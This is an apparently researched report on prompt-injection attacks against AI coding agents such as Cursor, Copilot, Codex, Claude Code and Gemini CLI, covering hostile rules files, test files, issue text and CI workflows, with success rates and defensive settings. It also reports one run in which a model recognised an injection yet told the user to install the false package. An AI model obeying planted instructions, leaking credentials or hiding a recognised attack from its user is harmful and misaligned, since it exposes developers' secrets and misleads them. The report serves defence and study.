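In March 2025, the security company Pillar Security demonstrated an attack on Cursor and GitHub Copilot called the Rules File Backdoor. Its researchers used invisible characters to hide instructions in a rules file. When a developer then asked for ordinary code, the agents added the attacker's code to it. This showed that a hostile instruction file could steer an agent, but a few examples aren't enough to estimate how often that would happen. Other researchers have since run similar attacks hundreds or thousands of times and counted the results.

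Success counts from these experiments need careful reading because "success" can mean that the agent followed the hostile text (for example, by running a command), that it warned the user before or after acting, or that data left the machine. An agent can run a command that fails to send any data, or warn the user about a theft that has already happened.

### AIShellJack's 314 attacks

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2025) reported the first large-scale test. The researchers built a system called AIShellJack and used it to test Cursor and GitHub Copilot with 314 attack instructions, which they based on an open library that security teams use to check their own monitoring. The instructions covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. These techniques ranged from gathering information about a system to searching it for passwords.

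For each test, the researchers planted one instruction in a rules file, opened a matching open-source project and asked the editor to refactor the code according to the rules. They ran each test once, with automatic approval turned on in both editors so that no approval prompt could interrupt the agent.

AIShellJack recorded a success when the agent ran a command that resembled the intended one. The match could be loose, but two researchers who checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand found the program 99.1% accurate. They also found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action, and the rest only part of it.

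When Cursor chose its own model, it ran a matching command in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. On the one project of the five used to compare models, Claude 4 Sonnet's rate was 69.1% in Cursor but 52.2% in Copilot, so the result depends on the program around the model as well as on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro in Copilot had the lowest rate, 41.1%. In most of its other tests, it ran only normal development commands.

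Cursor ran exfiltration commands in 25 of 45 tests (56%), the lowest rate for any kind of command. It ran 91% of the commands that gather information about a system. The 25 cases show that the agent ran a command meant to move data, but not that the data arrived anywhere.

Liu and colleagues also varied the wording of 20 of the attacks. Between 15 and 19 succeeded when they rephrased the user's request or changed the task altogether. Rewriting the text around the planted instruction had a much larger effect, with successes ranging from 0 to 19 even though the requested action stayed the same. Testing only the least effective version would have made Cursor look safe.

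In another experiment, the planted text directed the agent to write the command into the project's code instead of running it immediately. The code contained the command in 277 of 314 tests. A developer who later ran the program would also have run the command, without seeing an approval prompt from the agent.

These tests used editors and models from mid-2025, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The sensitivity to wording still matters because it affects how to interpret every later result.

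### Takedown and Cuckoo Attack

Two other groups published work that month that was closer to a security audit than to AIShellJack's repeated trials. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight coding agents, unnamed because disclosure to the vendors was still under way. They intercepted the messages between each agent and its model and read or reverse-engineered the agents' code. All eight agents loaded rule files from the project, and seven did so without telling the user.

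*Takedown* reports 15 weaknesses. By combining them, an attacker could run any command on five of the agents and, on four, take data from anywhere on the machine, all with default settings and no approval from the user. AIShellJack couldn't show whether approval prompts would have stopped its attacks, because its tests ran with the prompts turned off. In *Takedown*, flaws in five of the eight agents let the attacker avoid the prompts. That figure counts agents with a usable flaw, so it isn't a 63% attack success rate.

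Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Attack*, tested nine combinations of agent and editor. They put hostile text in online guidance that the agent consulted while setting up a project. The text led the agent to write a command into a configuration file, and other software would run that command later, for instance when the developer built the project. The agent wrote the command into the file in all nine combinations, and the researchers could execute commands this way in every agent except Cursor. Two major vendors had acknowledged the researchers' reports by the time the paper was submitted.

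The delay makes this attack hard to notice. A developer who asks for help with configuration expects the agent to edit a configuration file, and more than half of the participants in the researchers' user study delegated such tasks. The delay also makes the attack hard to measure. AIShellJack gave each editor at most 180 seconds to respond, so it could not have recorded a command that ran the next day.

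### How the user's task changes the result

In *Beyond the Payload* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues kept the attack fixed and varied what the user did. They put hostile code into 20 real open-source projects and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, one of four tasks in each run. They worded each request in four ways and supplied three sets of added guidance. With two ways of placing the hostile code, this made 1,920 runs.

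The hostile code was in build and test files rather than instruction files, but the experiment measured leaks and warnings separately. A run counted as a successful attack only if a server controlled by the researchers received a secret they had planted. A second model, GPT-4o, read the record of each run to judge whether the agent had warned the user. People checked 192 of these judgements and also counted 20 warnings, although they disagreed with GPT-4o about six runs. Codex could act without asking for approval throughout.

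| Task given to Codex | Secret reached the researchers' server | Agent warned the user |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and run the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

Zhu and colleagues report up to a 4.5-fold difference between tasks, but their highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of 5.3. Running the tests was the most dangerous task because leaks were frequent and warnings were rare. The low warning rates for bug fixes and features are less worrying than they look because fewer of those runs executed the hostile code.

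The researchers' explanation is that an agent treats a build file as something to inspect and a test file as something to run. In one pair of runs on the same project, Codex noticed a suspicious command in the build file while installing the project and warned the user. When asked to run the tests, it read the hostile test file, ran it and kept trying to make the tests pass. This explanation is plausible, but the hostile code was also in different places, in the build file for the installation and in a test file for the test run. The comparison between running tests and fixing bugs better isolates the effect of the task, since the hostile code was in test files for both.

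The user's wording had a smaller effect. Very short, incomplete requests led to a leak in 20.5% of runs, against 25.8% for plainly worded ones. In the example the researchers describe, the agent did less work and never reached the hostile test. The evidence that wording had any effect is weak, since the p-value for the four styles together was 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. Requests full of typing errors made no statistically significant difference.

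The user's task greatly affected how well these attacks worked, whereas AIShellJack's attacks worked about equally well whatever the user asked for. This is most likely because AIShellJack's hostile instructions were in a rules file, which an editor loads for almost any request. The hostile code here was in a test file, so it did nothing until something ran it.

One set of guidance included security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. These rules raised the warning rate to 14.8%, from 10.5% with no guidance. The leak rate barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.3%. According to the researchers, the warning often came too late to stop the code from running. Security advice in an instruction file can help a user discover a theft, but preventing one requires a setting that the program enforces.

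The researchers repeated the runs without added guidance on other agents and models. Codex leaked the secret in 23.0% of runs with GPT-5.5, almost the same as with GPT-5.4. OpenCode, an open-source agent, leaked it in 7.7% with GPT-5.4, and Claude Code leaked it in 6.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper also reports that Claude Code completed none of its 610 scored tasks. An agent that stops early may never reach the hostile code, so the low leak rate may not mean that Claude Code was the safest. The completion figures are also doubtful, because the paper gives both 64.3% and 36.8% for Codex under the same conditions.

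### What enters the model's context, and with what authority

An agent program assembles the model's context from many sources, including instruction files, tool descriptions and file names in the project. It labels each part with a role, such as system, user or tool. Companies train their models to give system messages more authority than user messages, and tool results the least. The same hostile sentence can therefore influence the model more or less depending on where the program loads it from.

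Li, Cui and colleagues (September 2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, mapped these sources in 12 agents, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. They used a model to search each agent's code for possible sources, then placed a random marker in each source and checked whether it appeared in the agent's requests to its model, and under which role. They also started the agent twice in the same project and once elsewhere to determine whether a source affected one session, one project or all of the user's work.

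The researchers confirmed 282 sources, from 15 in Claude Code to 41 in OpenClaw. Only 68 of them were instruction or memory files.

| Kind of source | Confirmed sources |
| :--- | :--- |
| Settings and other configuration files | 97 |
| Skills, MCP servers and other third-party components | 79 |
| Instruction and memory files | 68 |
| Information the program gathers about its surroundings | 38 |

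Commit messages and file names are the easiest sources to overlook. When Claude Code 2.1.88 started, it added the five most recent commit messages to its system-level context, so anyone who had written one of those commits could put text there. Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline included file names. The map of sources is probably slightly incomplete, because the automated search found 28 of the 30 sources that the researchers had identified by hand in Codex, and 38 of 42 in Gemini CLI.

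Nearly two-thirds of the sources, 183, entered the context as system messages. Codex and Claude Code gave a project's instruction file the authority of a user message, while Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode and several others gave similar files the authority of a system message. A team that shares one `AGENTS.md` across several agents may not realise that some give it more authority than others.

Agents also differed in which instruction files they loaded. Gemini CLI searched every folder below the one where it started. Claude Code loaded a `CLAUDE.md` when it worked with other files in the same folder, even if the folder came from a downloaded archive. If a project contained `AGENTS.override.md`, Codex read that file instead of `AGENTS.md`. Someone who checked only the instruction file at the top of the project could miss all of these files.

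Li and colleagues then tested whether hostile text could move from a source with little authority or a short life to one that has more authority or lasts longer. A web page has little authority, and its text normally disappears when the session ends. But if the page leads the agent to copy an instruction into the project's memory file, later sessions will load that instruction as guidance. The researchers tested each route in two sessions. In the first, the agent received the hostile text. They then removed the original text, started a second session with an unrelated task and looked for a harmless sign that the agent had followed the instruction, such as a set phrase in its reply.

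The researchers identified 1,761 possible routes. With GPT-5.5, the text reached its new location and entered the second session on 1,315 routes, and the agent obeyed it on 1,034, or 59% of all the routes identified. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, obeyed on 1,028. These figures count the routes that worked when tested and cannot be compared with AIShellJack's percentages. The test did not involve stealing any data.

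With approvals switched off, 10 of the 12 agents could also change their own configuration files. Claude Code and Aider still asked the user first, though Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode now lets it make such edits without asking.

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released versions that mitigate the reported threats. The researchers want every vendor to publish a list of the sources its agent loads, with the role and lifetime of each. Defenders could use the list to decide which files to check, which is now hard to do without reading the agent's code.

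### Rule files that recommend a false package

*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct recent test of hostile instruction files. The researchers planted an instruction to use a different package (a reusable code library) from the one a task needed. An attacker who had published the false package could then run code on the machine of anyone who used it. The researchers' own packages were harmless, only printing a message, and were kept in a private copy of the public package index.

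The experiments used eight agents and 13 models, with manual confirmation switched off in all of them. Each run was scored on whether the agent's finished code imported the false package, and whether that code also ran successfully and the package printed its message. No data left any machine, although a package in a real attack could have sent some out.

The main tests used OpenHands, an open-source agent, with five openly available models. On average, the finished code imported the false package in 79.3% of cases and also ran it in 67.7%. These rates are close to the best an attacker could hope for, because a program had repeatedly rewritten the planted instruction and kept the versions that worked best on the same agent and model. A handwritten attack with the same aim, tested on the same agent and models, had rates of only 15.0% and 11.4%, so better wording increased the import rate about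 fivefold.

The tuned text also worked on products it had not been tuned for. In Cursor, the import rate ranged from 69% to 98%, depending on the package and model. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more resistant, with rates of 31% to 59%. With OpenHands, more capable models tended to be more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models following instructions more faithfully, which developers normally want when they write a rules file.

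The import rate again depended on the kind of task. It averaged 79.3% when the agent was asked to write a new program, but fell to 18.6% when the agent had to change several files in an existing project. The researchers suggest that the surrounding code diluted the hostile instruction. Most professional work involves existing projects, so the lower figure may be more relevant, but it comes from only 43 tasks and a different set of packages.

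The researchers also read the full records of 87 Claude Code runs in which the instruction planted in `CLAUDE.md` targeted NumPy, a widely used mathematics package.

| What Claude Code did | Runs |
| :--- | :--- |
| Used the false package and cited the project's instructions | 22 |
| Used it without mentioning the instruction | 2 |
| Recognised the attack but used the false package anyway | 3 |
| Used it at first, then returned to NumPy when the import failed | 33 |
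| Refused because the instruction looked suspicious | 16 |
| Used NumPy and did not mention the instruction | 11 |

The official success rate, counted from the first three rows, is 31%. Claude Code also followed the instruction at first in another 33 runs, which brings the total to 60 of 87, or 69%. It changed course in those 33 runs because an error message showed that the package was missing. If the package had already been on the machine, many of those runs might have ended differently.

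The three runs in the third row are a reason not to rely on a model's ability to recognise an attack. In the one that the researchers reproduce, the model identified the instruction as prompt injection in its reasoning and decided to tell the user, but its message did not mention an attack and gave instructions for installing the false package. By contrast, in the refusals the researchers reproduce, Claude Code used NumPy and told the user that the instruction in `CLAUDE.md` was an attack.

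Software that scans for prompt injection did not reliably distinguish hostile rule files from ordinary ones. The researchers ran five detectors on 100 ordinary rule files and 100 copies with a planted instruction. One detector missed every hostile file. The detector that caught the most still missed 20% of them and wrongly flagged 34% of the ordinary files. Rule files consist of instructions to a model, so a detector that looks for such instructions will find them in harmless files too.

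### Which outcomes the studies measured

The four studies that report percentages did not count the same events. The table gives one result from each.

| Study | Agent followed the text | Agent warned the user | Data left the machine |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| AIShellJack, Cursor choosing its model | 66.9% to 84.1% of tests | Not counted | Not counted |
| *Beyond the Payload*, Codex with GPT-5.4 | Not counted separately | 11.8% of runs | 23.5% of runs |
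| Context study, GPT-5.5 | 59% of routes | Not counted | Not tested |
| Package study, 87 Claude Code runs | 69% at first, 31% in the finished code | Not counted separately | Not tested |

None of the four measured how often an agent reads a hostile instruction file, collects a secret and sends it to an attacker. AIShellJack's exfiltration commands come closest. Only *Beyond the Payload* measured how often data left the machine, and its hostile code was not in an instruction file. A defender can only estimate the risk of the complete theft roughly, by combining results from different agents, models and kinds of attack.

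### Approval settings and current models

AIShellJack, *Beyond the Payload* and the package study all ran without approval prompts, so their rates mostly describe what a model will try to do when nothing stops it. Approval prompts would have let a person refuse many of AIShellJack's commands. They would have helped less in *Beyond the Payload*, where the most dangerous action was running the project's tests. The user had asked the agent to run them, and a prompt naming the test command would not have revealed the test file's contents.

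The package study ran Claude Code with its permission checks off, and *Beyond the Payload* did not evaluate other permission modes. Neither result shows how well auto mode, Claude Code's current default, protects people.

No study tested the leading models on sale in December 2026. GPT-5.5, dated April 2026, was among the newest models in these experiments. Newer models may resist hostile instructions better, but these results are no reason to assume so. GPT-5.5 leaked about as often as GPT-5.4 in Codex, and more capable models tended to be more vulnerable in the package study.

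Developers also publish their own measurements in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and safety tests. To use such a figure, a defender needs to know which agent program ran the model, whether approvals or a classifier were active, whether the testers adapted the hostile text to that model, and how many attempts the attacker had. A model that resists a fixed set of old attacks 99% of the time may do much worse against someone who keeps revising the text.

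### Why a success rate is not a probability of being attacked

In every test, the researchers gave the agent the hostile text, so a success rate of 84% measures how often the attack worked once the agent had it. A developer's actual risk also depends on how often hostile files reach similar developers, which none of these experiments measured.

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 developers each download a shared rules file, and one file in 1,000 is hostile. Ten developers receive a hostile file. If 60% of their agents follow it, six agents attempt the theft, and if half of those attempts find both a secret and a way to send it out, three developers lose data. That is 0.03% of the original group, although the agents' success rate in a laboratory, where every agent receives a hostile file, would be 60%. The share of developers who lose data therefore depends heavily on how many receive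 a hostile file.

If an attacker targets a specific team and can get a file into its repository, the team's chance of encountering hostile text is close to 100%. With the other assumptions unchanged, each developer who uses the file then has a 30% chance of losing data.

The rate also depends on which attacks the researchers chose. AIShellJack classed 113 of its 314 attacks as ways to avoid a computer's defences and only nine as exfiltration. With more exfiltration attacks, the overall rate for Cursor would probably have been lower. Real attackers tend to keep the methods that work and drop the rest, so an average that includes poor attacks can understate the danger from a skilled attacker.

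A low rate can also be misleading because a hostile instruction file stays in the project and loads again in each new session. If an agent had a 10% chance of following the file each time, and the sessions were independent, it would have a 65% chance of following it at least once in ten sessions. Real sessions are not fully independent, because the same agent working on the same project may refuse every time or comply every time. AIShellJack ran each test only once, and *Beyond the Payload* spread its runs over many projects instead of repeating them, so neither shows which pattern is more common.

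These rates are more useful for comparing conditions within a single study, where the researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same. The clearest such result for defenders is in *Beyond the Payload*, where asking an agent to run an unfamiliar project's tests was much riskier than asking it to fix a bug. Developers can reduce that risk by running the tests in a sandbox without access to credentials or open internet access.

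## Coding agents in automated build systems

Many teams run their tests on a build server, a separate machine that automatically downloads and checks each proposed change. Some now run coding agents there too, to review pull requests, sort bug reports or fix failing tests. This keeps hostile code off developers' own machines, but a build server often holds more valuable credentials than a developer does.

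GitHub Actions is GitHub's automated build service. A file in the repository, called a workflow, lists the steps to run when something happens, such as someone opening a pull request. GitHub runs the steps on a machine called a runner. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish an action, a ready-made component that adds their agent to a workflow. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub in September 2026 and found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's action, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's.

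Coding agents in automated build systems run unattended, so nobody can answer a permission prompt or notice that something looks wrong. In a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue or a pull request, and the workflow may pass its text to the agent within seconds. The runner may hold cloud credentials, keys for publishing packages and a GitHub token for the repository (Microsoft, 2026).

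As a safeguard, GitHub by default withholds a repository's secrets from workflows started by a pull request from a fork, which is somebody else's copy of the repository. But the agent needs an API key to reach its model, so maintainers who want automatic reviews of outside contributions have a reason to choose `pull_request_target`, a trigger that makes the secrets available.

### A trust prompt that nobody can see

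Anthropic treats the folder trust prompt as the security boundary for a project's configuration, but Claude Code never shows the prompt in headless runs, which are started with `-p`. Anthropic says these runs still execute the project's hooks and connect to the servers in its `.mcp.json`, even in a folder nobody has ever trusted. Claude Code doesn't ask about each server either. Without an answer, it allows hooks and servers rather than blocking them.

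Adversa AI's TrustFall attack, which works through a project's MCP server, needed someone to press Enter on a developer's machine but not on a build server. There, a branch containing a hostile `.mcp.json` was enough, because Anthropic's action turns on the project's servers automatically. In a test on its own repository, Adversa AI planted a fake secret on the runner, and the MCP server sent it out seconds after the workflow started. The company advises running Claude Code only on reviewed branches, keeping production credentials off the runner, and requiring a person to check any pull request that changes `.mcp.json`.

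### Gemini CLI's automatic trust and unenforced allowlist

Gemini CLI had a similar weakness, which Google accepted as a vulnerability and fixed. In headless runs, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder and loaded the folder's configuration and environment variables, according to Google's advisory of 24 April 2026, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). If the workflow was reviewing a stranger's pull request, those files came from the stranger. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-12537, states that a malicious `.gemini/.env` file could run code on the host before the sandbox started.

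The same advisory covers a second flaw. In `--yolo` mode, Gemini CLI approves tool calls automatically. Google recommended that workflows handling public issues also use a strict allowlist, limiting the agent to a few safe commands. But in this mode Gemini CLI ignored the list's limits on which shell commands could run, so an entry meant to allow only `echo` allowed any shell command.

An attacker could exploit the first flaw by putting a hostile file in the folder, regardless of what the model did. The second flaw required only text that the agent would read, but the attack failed unless the model followed the instructions in that text. A workflow exposed to both flaws could not rely on the trust check or the allowlist.

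Google fixed both flaws by releasing Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of its action. Headless runs now need explicit trust before they load a project's configuration, and the allowlist applies in `--yolo` mode. The action normally runs the latest Gemini CLI, but maintainers have to manually update any workflow that names an older version.

Teams that rely on CVE records would have learned of the problem late. It had no CVE number when The Hacker News (2026) covered the advisory in April, and the record appeared only on 24 June. The record's description omits the allowlist flaw. The record gives a severity of 10 out of 10 and, on the day of publication, listed no known exploitation. *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, also shows a score of 7.8 under an older version of the scoring system, although Google's advisory gives 10 under that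 version too.

### PromptPwnd and the text of an issue

An attacker may not need to add a file to the project. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman, Aikido Security, December 2025) describes workflows that put the text of issues, pull requests or commit messages directly into an agent's prompt.

One of them was in Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, where an agent sorted new issues. The agent had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. Its allowlist let it print text and view, edit or comment on issues. In a private copy of the repository that held only test credentials, Daelman submitted an issue containing extra instructions. The agent followed them and wrote two of the credentials into the issue. Anyone could have read them if the repository had been public.

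Each of the four commands was reasonable for an agent that sorts issues, but editing a public issue can also send data out. The workflow passed the issue's text through environment variables, a standard precaution that kept the shell from running it as a command but did not stop the model from treating the text as an instruction. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

The workflow's settings determine whether a stranger can start the agent. By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions run only for users who can write to the repository. An operator can remove this restriction with `allowed_non_write_users: "*"` for Claude Code or `allow-users: "*"` for Codex. Daelman calls the Claude Code setting extremely dangerous. In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could trigger such a workflow could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token, even if the prompt didn't include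 the attacker's text, because Claude fetched that text with its own tools. For the attack to work on Codex, the operator must also have weakened a second setting, which by default removes the agent's administrator rights on the runner.

Aikido found affected workflows at at least five Fortune 500 companies. It recommends giving agents fewer tools, keeping outsiders' text out of prompts, limiting which network addresses can use a GitHub token, and treating an agent's output as untrusted code. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), a study of 1,033 AI-assisted actions, distinguishes hostile text that reaches an agent's prompt from hostile influence that passes through the agent's output into a later script. Taking away the agent's tools doesn't prevent the second kind, because the later script performs the harmful action.

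### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, reported similar attacks on tools from three vendors. Guan named the method Comment and Control because the attacker sends instructions and receives credentials through GitHub, without needing a server. The table combines Guan's post, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), with later details from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

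| Tool | Where the hostile text was | What started the agent | Vendor's response |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Someone opened the pull request | Rated it 9.4 out of 10, blocked one command and updated the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Someone posted the issue or a comment | Added warnings to the system prompt |
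| GitHub Copilot Agent | Part of an issue that GitHub doesn't display | A maintainer assigned the issue to Copilot | Called it a known architectural limitation |

Copilot had the most protection. GitHub removed credentials from the environment of the agent's shell commands, scanned the agent's commits for secrets and limited its network access with a firewall. But the agent's other processes still held the credentials, the scanner recognised secrets only in their usual formats, and the firewall had to allow access to GitHub, where Copilot publishes its work. An attacker could therefore collect the secrets from a pull request.

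All three vendors confirmed the findings and paid Guan's team rewards of $100 (Anthropic), $1,337 (Google) and $500 (GitHub). Guan told SecurityWeek that the fixes left the main problem in place. Google's warnings didn't change which tools the agent had, and Anthropic had blocked one command instead of allowing only those a review needs. Guan hadn't attempted a full attack after Anthropic's fix, so his criticism of that fix is a judgement about its design. Anthropic told him that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

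A flaw that Microsoft found weeks later supports Guan's view. In Anthropic's general-purpose action, Claude Code could remove credentials from the environment of shell commands, but its file-reading tool could still read them from a system file. Anthropic blocked access to such files in version 2.1.128, six days after Microsoft's report, but any other routes to a credential stay open as long as it remains on the runner.

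Members of Guan's team later built a program to look for such workflows automatically. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,174 GitHub workflows, involving 15 actions, that an outsider could hijack. The count includes vulnerable workflows whether or not anyone attacked them.

### Removing privileges from a pull request reviewer

Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two" for these workflows. Each workflow should have at most two of the following: untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. This rule is close to Willison's lethal trifecta.

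Suppose a public project has an agent review every pull request, including those from strangers, in a workflow that can use the project's secrets.

- **Text inputs:** the title, description and comments; the changed files and commit messages; and any instruction files, settings or server definitions on the branch.
- **Credentials:** a deployment key, a GitHub token that can write to the repository, and the API key for the model.
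- **Outbound actions:** posting a review, pushing a commit, making a network request, and writing to the workflow's public log.

Three credentials and four channels make 12 pairs. The team can't remove all untrusted text, because the agent has to read the proposed change. But the team can stop the branch containing that change from supplying configuration, by using the main branch's configuration files or none at all. The team has to do this first, because a hook or MCP server from the proposed branch could send out secrets without a tool call, no matter which tools the team later removes.

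It also keeps hostile text from gaining extra authority. Isbarov and colleagues put the same instructions in a pull request's description and in an instruction file on its branch. In ten of 14 comparisons across seven models, the instructions worked in the file but not in the description. Two other models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted the instruction files. The researchers ran each test only five times, so even an attack that never worked in the tests could have a true success rate of up to 43%. They used live workflows because simulations can miss credentials that exist only on a real runner. The best of three simulators they tried identified four of 14 attacks that worked in practice.

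The team then removes privileges one step at a time. In the table, a credential counts as within reach if it is in the agent's process or in any file on the runner.

| Change, keeping the earlier ones | Credentials | Channels | Pairs |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| None yet | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Move the deployment key to a separate workflow | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Make the agent's GitHub token read-only, and have a separate job post the review | 2 | 3 | 6 |
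| Remove the shell and web tools, and keep the agent's full output out of the public log | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Keep the GitHub token away from the agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hold the model's API key in a gateway outside the runner | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The standard step that downloads the code saves the GitHub token in git's configuration, where the agent can read it, unless the workflow sets `persist-credentials: false`. In tests by Isbarov and colleagues, adding this line reduced successful attacks from nine to six, and the agent could still complete all five ordinary reviews. The gateway in the last step adds the API key to each model request, so the agent never holds it.

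The remaining channel is the review itself, which the attacker can read. On a developer's machine, closing a channel usually removes more ways to leak a secret than protecting a single secret does. But a public reviewer has to publish something, so this team has to remove the credentials instead. The job that posts the review still has a token with write access, so it must handle the agent's output only as text.

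A pull request can mislead an AI reviewer even if the reviewer has no credentials or shell access. In another of Isbarov and colleagues' tests, a pull request contained a security flaw and a `CLAUDE.md` file telling the reviewer to ignore code of that kind. Claude missed the flaw, though it had reported it when the file was absent. A person should therefore still decide whether to merge. An attacker can also run up the project's bill by triggering reviews, so the project needs a spending limit.

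The protections can also limit the agent's usefulness as a reviewer. When Isbarov and colleagues combined the `persist-credentials` setting with fewer tools and removed Markdown files from the branch, two of the nine attacks still worked and the agent completed four of the five ordinary reviews. Accepting pull requests only from trusted authors stopped the last two attacks, but the agent then completed three of the five reviews, and outsiders got no automatic review.

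### Vendors' advice for headless runs

The main way to exclude a project's configuration from Claude Code is the `--bare` option. Anthropic says it skips hooks, skills, custom commands, subagents, plugins, MCP servers, automatic memory and `CLAUDE.md`. The agent can still use the shell and read and edit files, so a review agent that shouldn't run commands also needs a deny rule for Bash. Anthropic also says bare mode can't use a subscription login, and its example puts an API key in an environment variable.

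Anthropic's list of what `--bare` skips doesn't include the project's settings file, which can set environment variables that take effect at start-up in a headless run and redirect model requests. According to the unofficial *Claude Code CLI Reference*, the `--setting-sources` option restricts which layers of settings and `CLAUDE.md` files load. Choosing only the user layer should exclude the repository's settings and `CLAUDE.md` files. Restrictions that every build must follow belong in an organisation's managed settings.

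Google's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* bases its advice on who supplies the data. If everything comes from trusted collaborators, the operator can declare the folder trusted by setting an environment variable. If outsiders can contribute, the operator should first give the GitHub token minimal permissions, limit the agent to a few tools for listing, reading and searching files, and preferably have a maintainer start each review by hand. The operator then sets the same variable, so Gemini CLI trusts the folder in both cases, and a project open to outsiders depends entirely on the other restrictions for protection.

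Operators should check the variable's name against their installed version, because Google's advisory calls it `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE`, while its guidance calls it `GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE`.

Having a maintainer start each review by hand helps only if the maintainer sees what the agent will read. Fendley and colleagues warn that an attacker can hide text from the maintainer or change text the maintainer has already checked. The workflow should therefore review the exact version that the maintainer approved.

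Other sources advise against using headless runs on untrusted material at all. *CLI Flags and Environment Variables*, an unofficial copy of Claude Code's help text, warns that `-p`, the flag for headless runs, skips the trust prompt and should be used only in trusted directories. Daily AI Bites quotes a similar warning from Anthropic's documentation that the company's security review action "should only be used to review trusted PRs".

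That works for a company whose repository accepts changes only from its own staff. For a public project, it rules out reviewing strangers' contributions, where an automatic security review would be most useful. The term "trusted repository" can also be misleading, because the folder on the runner may contain a stranger's branch even when the project's maintainers are trustworthy. Before a headless run, the operator has to decide whether to trust everyone who wrote something the agent will load or read.

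## What developers pre-approve, and what the saved approvals reveal

Many of the attacks described so far depend on an approval the developer gave earlier, such as an allow rule for a network command. Claude Code keeps a developer's approvals for a project in `.claude/settings.local.json`. This file should stay on the developer's machine, but thousands of developers have uploaded theirs to public repositories. These files show what people allow an agent to do without asking first, and some also contain passwords and access keys.

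### Permissions in 18,470 public settings files

The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 of these files from GitHub and counted the permissions in them. The table shows how many files let Claude Code use a command with any arguments.

| Command | What it does | Share of files |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| `find` | Searches for files, and can also start other programs | 29.0% |
| `rm` | Deletes files | 22.2% |
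| `curl` | Downloads or uploads data | 21.3% |
| `git push` | Publishes code | 19.7% |
| `python` or `python3` | Runs any Python program | 14.5% |
| `node` | Runs any JavaScript program | 14.4% |
| `bash` | Opens a shell, which can run any command | 2.6% |

Both `curl` and `git push` can send data off the machine. UpGuard doesn't report how many files allowed both, so the share that allowed at least one could be from 21.3% to 41.0%. Claude Code reads files in the project folder without asking, so in projects that allowed either command, it could read any secret stored there and send it out without asking for approval. An attacker would still have needed to get a hostile instruction to the model.

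UpGuard points out that a `git push` approval lets the agent push to any repository the developer can write to, not just the current project's. An approval given in a hobby project could therefore help an attacker change an employer's code.

Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule. Developers may restrict their agents more than this figure implies, because "Yes, and don't ask again" adds only allow rules to the file, and developers can keep their deny rules in their user settings. Developers also don't always choose broad allow rules deliberately. According to UpGuard, Claude Code may suggest a rule that covers a command with any arguments, so a developer who meant to approve one download may have approved all of them.

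The sample may not represent Claude Code's users. Developers who upload a local settings file may be less careful than average, or may be working on personal projects where little is at stake. Companies that keep their code private don't appear. The files also don't show which permission mode the developer used or whether a sandbox was on.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for a program such as Python or Node.js, which in practice allows almost as much. It is unclear whether these two figures are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. Even if they cover only those with rules, about 21% of all users had a rule for a program such as Python or Node.js, so such rules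 are not limited to people who publish their settings.

Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode, where allow rules make no difference.

### How a saved approval can contain a password

A saved approval can expose a secret even if nobody attacks the agent. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks Claude Code to look something up in a test database. Claude proposes a command containing the database password, which it took from the project's configuration. The developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", and Claude Code saves the whole command, including the password, as an allow rule.

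A broad rule permits more than the developer needed, while an exact rule stores whatever was in the command, including any password. Cornelißen recommends approving patterns instead of individual commands, such as with one rule for all of a project's npm scripts. That keeps passwords out of the settings file, but such a rule can allow arbitrary code to run. Putting the password in an environment variable is safer because the saved rule then contains only the variable's name, though the agent may still be able to read its value.

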